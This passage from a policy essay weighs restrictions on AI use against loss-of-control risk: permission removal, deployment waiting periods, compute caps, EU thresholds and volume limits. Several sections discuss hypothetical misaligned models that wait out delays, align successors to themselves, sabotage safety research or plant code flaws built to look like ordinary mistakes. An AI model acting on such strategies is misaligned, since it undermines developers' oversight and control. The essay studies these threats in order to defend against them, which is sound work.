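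The paper's example is derivative classification, which means marking a new document that reuses classified information. Suppose the correct action is to copy the "secret" marking from the source, and a wrong one is to delete the marking and email the document to a contractor. Both require permission to edit the marking, but only the wrong action requires permission to send email outside the agency. Removing the email permission blocks that mistake without interfering with the job.

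But if the wrong action is to mark the document "unclassified" and leave it in a shared folder, it may require the same permissions as the correct one. If it does, the method identifies no permissions to remove, and the agency needs a person to check the marking.

Starting from a system's errors also suits random failures better than deliberate ones, because a model waiting for its opportunity would have no reason to get the classification question wrong. The agency could partly correct for this by working backwards from every wrong option on the test, including those the model did not choose. The restrictions would then no longer depend on the model's honesty, but they would still cover only the mistakes the test writers had imagined. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* presents the method as a complement to threat modelling and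 monitoring, and acknowledges that benchmarks can be unrealistic, incomplete and recognisable as tests.

### When the most valuable use is also among the most dangerous

AI research is the hardest case for targeted restriction because a misaligned model could use it to influence its successors, but it is also where AI companies gain most from their own models. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the finding that AI's research work probably caused most of the speed-up. If that finding is right, then on the central estimate a company that stopped using AI in its research would slow from twice the old pace to less than 1.5 times the old pace. If it acted alone, its rivals would continue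 at full speed.

Some of the loss is avoidable, because some research tasks are more dangerous than others. In the training-data example, most of the good opportunities came from the few tasks in which an agent both wrote and approved the data. If a person approved the data instead, the agent could no longer do both, but it could still design experiments and analyse results. This is harder to do for code, because a researcher who approves thousands of lines a day may not read them all.

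Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a similar division for national policy. If automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that such measures would do more good than harm, and want the government to prepare for them but not impose them yet.

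Another option is to let companies use AI for research, but only older models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes a minimum of nine months since the model finished training. A model capable of sabotaging research would get the chance later, and outsiders would have more time to study each model before it helped build the next. An older model could still be misaligned, and some models might wait out the nine months before sabotaging research.

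The most common objection to all such limits in the United States is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that this is less likely than many people think. It puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from. Each step in capability also takes many times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about 30% of a step.

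ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the United States' lead over China, while longer delays before public release would probably preserve it. But delaying release does little to restrict companies' internal use of their models, where most of the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic describes begin.

### What the rules count

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that both the Act and a 2023 order by President Biden included thresholds based on computing power. President Trump later revoked the order. Under the Act, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include its number of registered end users and business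 users. A model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

These numbers determine which models the duties cover, but they do not limit how much anyone may use a model. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as bad medical advice. It is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage inside an AI company, because an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 has no outside users.

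The Act's criteria do mention the tools a model can use. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, goes further. It lists access to tools and critical infrastructure, the degree of human oversight and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. Companies that follow it must also assess and mitigate the risk of losing control of a model. The Code covers the right factors but leaves each company to decide how much weight to give them, so a company could comply by measuring usage carefully and describing access only briefly.

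Control of nuclear weapons is the clearest case of an AI use governments have tried to rule out entirely. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them. Stix and colleagues say nobody should give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

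This restriction is easy to justify because it covers a single, extremely rare decision that people already make. Since no model should be given that decision, nobody has to estimate how often one would misuse the authority. But the restriction does not bar AI from the early-warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform the decision, so a false report from an AI system could still lead a human to launch. The presidents' statement also created no way to check that either country complies with it.

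Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would temporarily bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve the capabilities of future frontier models (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The ban would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The company could meanwhile use the model for other work. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

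The wording leaves two gaps. A company might avoid the wait by introducing a series of small improvements, none significantly greater than the last. And because the limit applies only to improving capabilities, a new model could start on safety research at once, although several of the pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic describes involve sabotaging safety research.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would close both gaps. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing during a fixed wait, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply once a version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so several small improvements could together trigger it. The auditor would not have to decide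 what counts as AI research, but the rule would also delay harmless internal work.

How much time Amodei's proposal would buy is a separate question. Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both calculated the delay with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
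|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both calculations rely on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement.

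Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about four extra months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an agreement with China.

Measuring the proposal only by delay undervalues it, however, because the company can study the new model during the wait. But 14 days is probably too short for that. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and annawang notes that problems involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to appear. A patient model would cause no such problems during the wait, so the wait would help only if researchers could find the flaw by examining the model itself, without first seeing it misbehave.

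Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, which Lifland estimates will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. According to The Straits Times, the postponement helped Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Some of those could have been openings for a misaligned model.

### The case for limiting volume

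Every targeted rule requires someone to decide which tasks, permissions or models it covers. A limit on overall AI use reduces the number of dangerous tasks without such a list, including those nobody has recognised as dangerous, such as ordinary jobs in which an agent finds a password or a way out of its test environment.

AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. An auditor would still have to confirm that the outside customers were real and that the company was not buying back AI-generated training data from them. But this would be easier than reading millions of agent transcripts to decide which work helped build the next model. The same percentages would apply to every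 frontier company, so a government would find it harder to use the rule to punish a company it disliked.

This proposal limits the volume of only one dangerous use of AI, and total use could even rise if the company served more customers. It would slow AI research considerably but do much less to stop a patient model already working on that research. Suppose research takes up half of a company's computing power and gives the model 100 good opportunities a year. If opportunities fell in proportion, a cut to 5% would leave an average of ten a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year would still be over 99.9%. AI Futures Project itself says that if a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the right response is to withdraw that model, which a cap on computing power does not require.

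The case for reducing overall use is much stronger for harms that add up. Suppose a model that advises companies on purchases slightly favours one supplier. No single purchase is high-stakes, so a list of dangerous tasks would include none of them, but over a million purchases the bias could ruin the supplier's competitors. Halving the number of purchases the model advises on would roughly halve the damage. Halving use would also roughly halve the damage from most random failures.

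Volume limits can work even better against a model that commits many small acts of sabotage, if it needs a certain number of them to succeed. For example, a model might plant subtle flaws in code, of which an average of ten a year go undetected, and be able to cause a catastrophe only after at least ten go undetected. If the flaws are independent, it has a 54% chance of reaching ten within the year. Halving its use lowers the expected number to five and the chance of reaching ten to 3%.

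| Flaws needed for a catastrophe | Chance with full use (10 flaws expected) | Chance with half the use (5 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 56% |
| 10 | 54% | 3% |

The advantage would shrink if the model noticed the cut and planted flaws twice as often, though this would raise its risk of detection on each task. It would also shrink if the flaws stayed in the code from year to year, because they would eventually add up to ten. If the work is safety research, halving it halves the useful results as well as the sabotage.

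Code reviewers who found and removed half of the flaws would reduce the chance just as much, with no loss of useful work. But they would have to recognise flaws that the model had designed to look like ordinary mistakes, whereas cutting use works even if nobody can recognise them.
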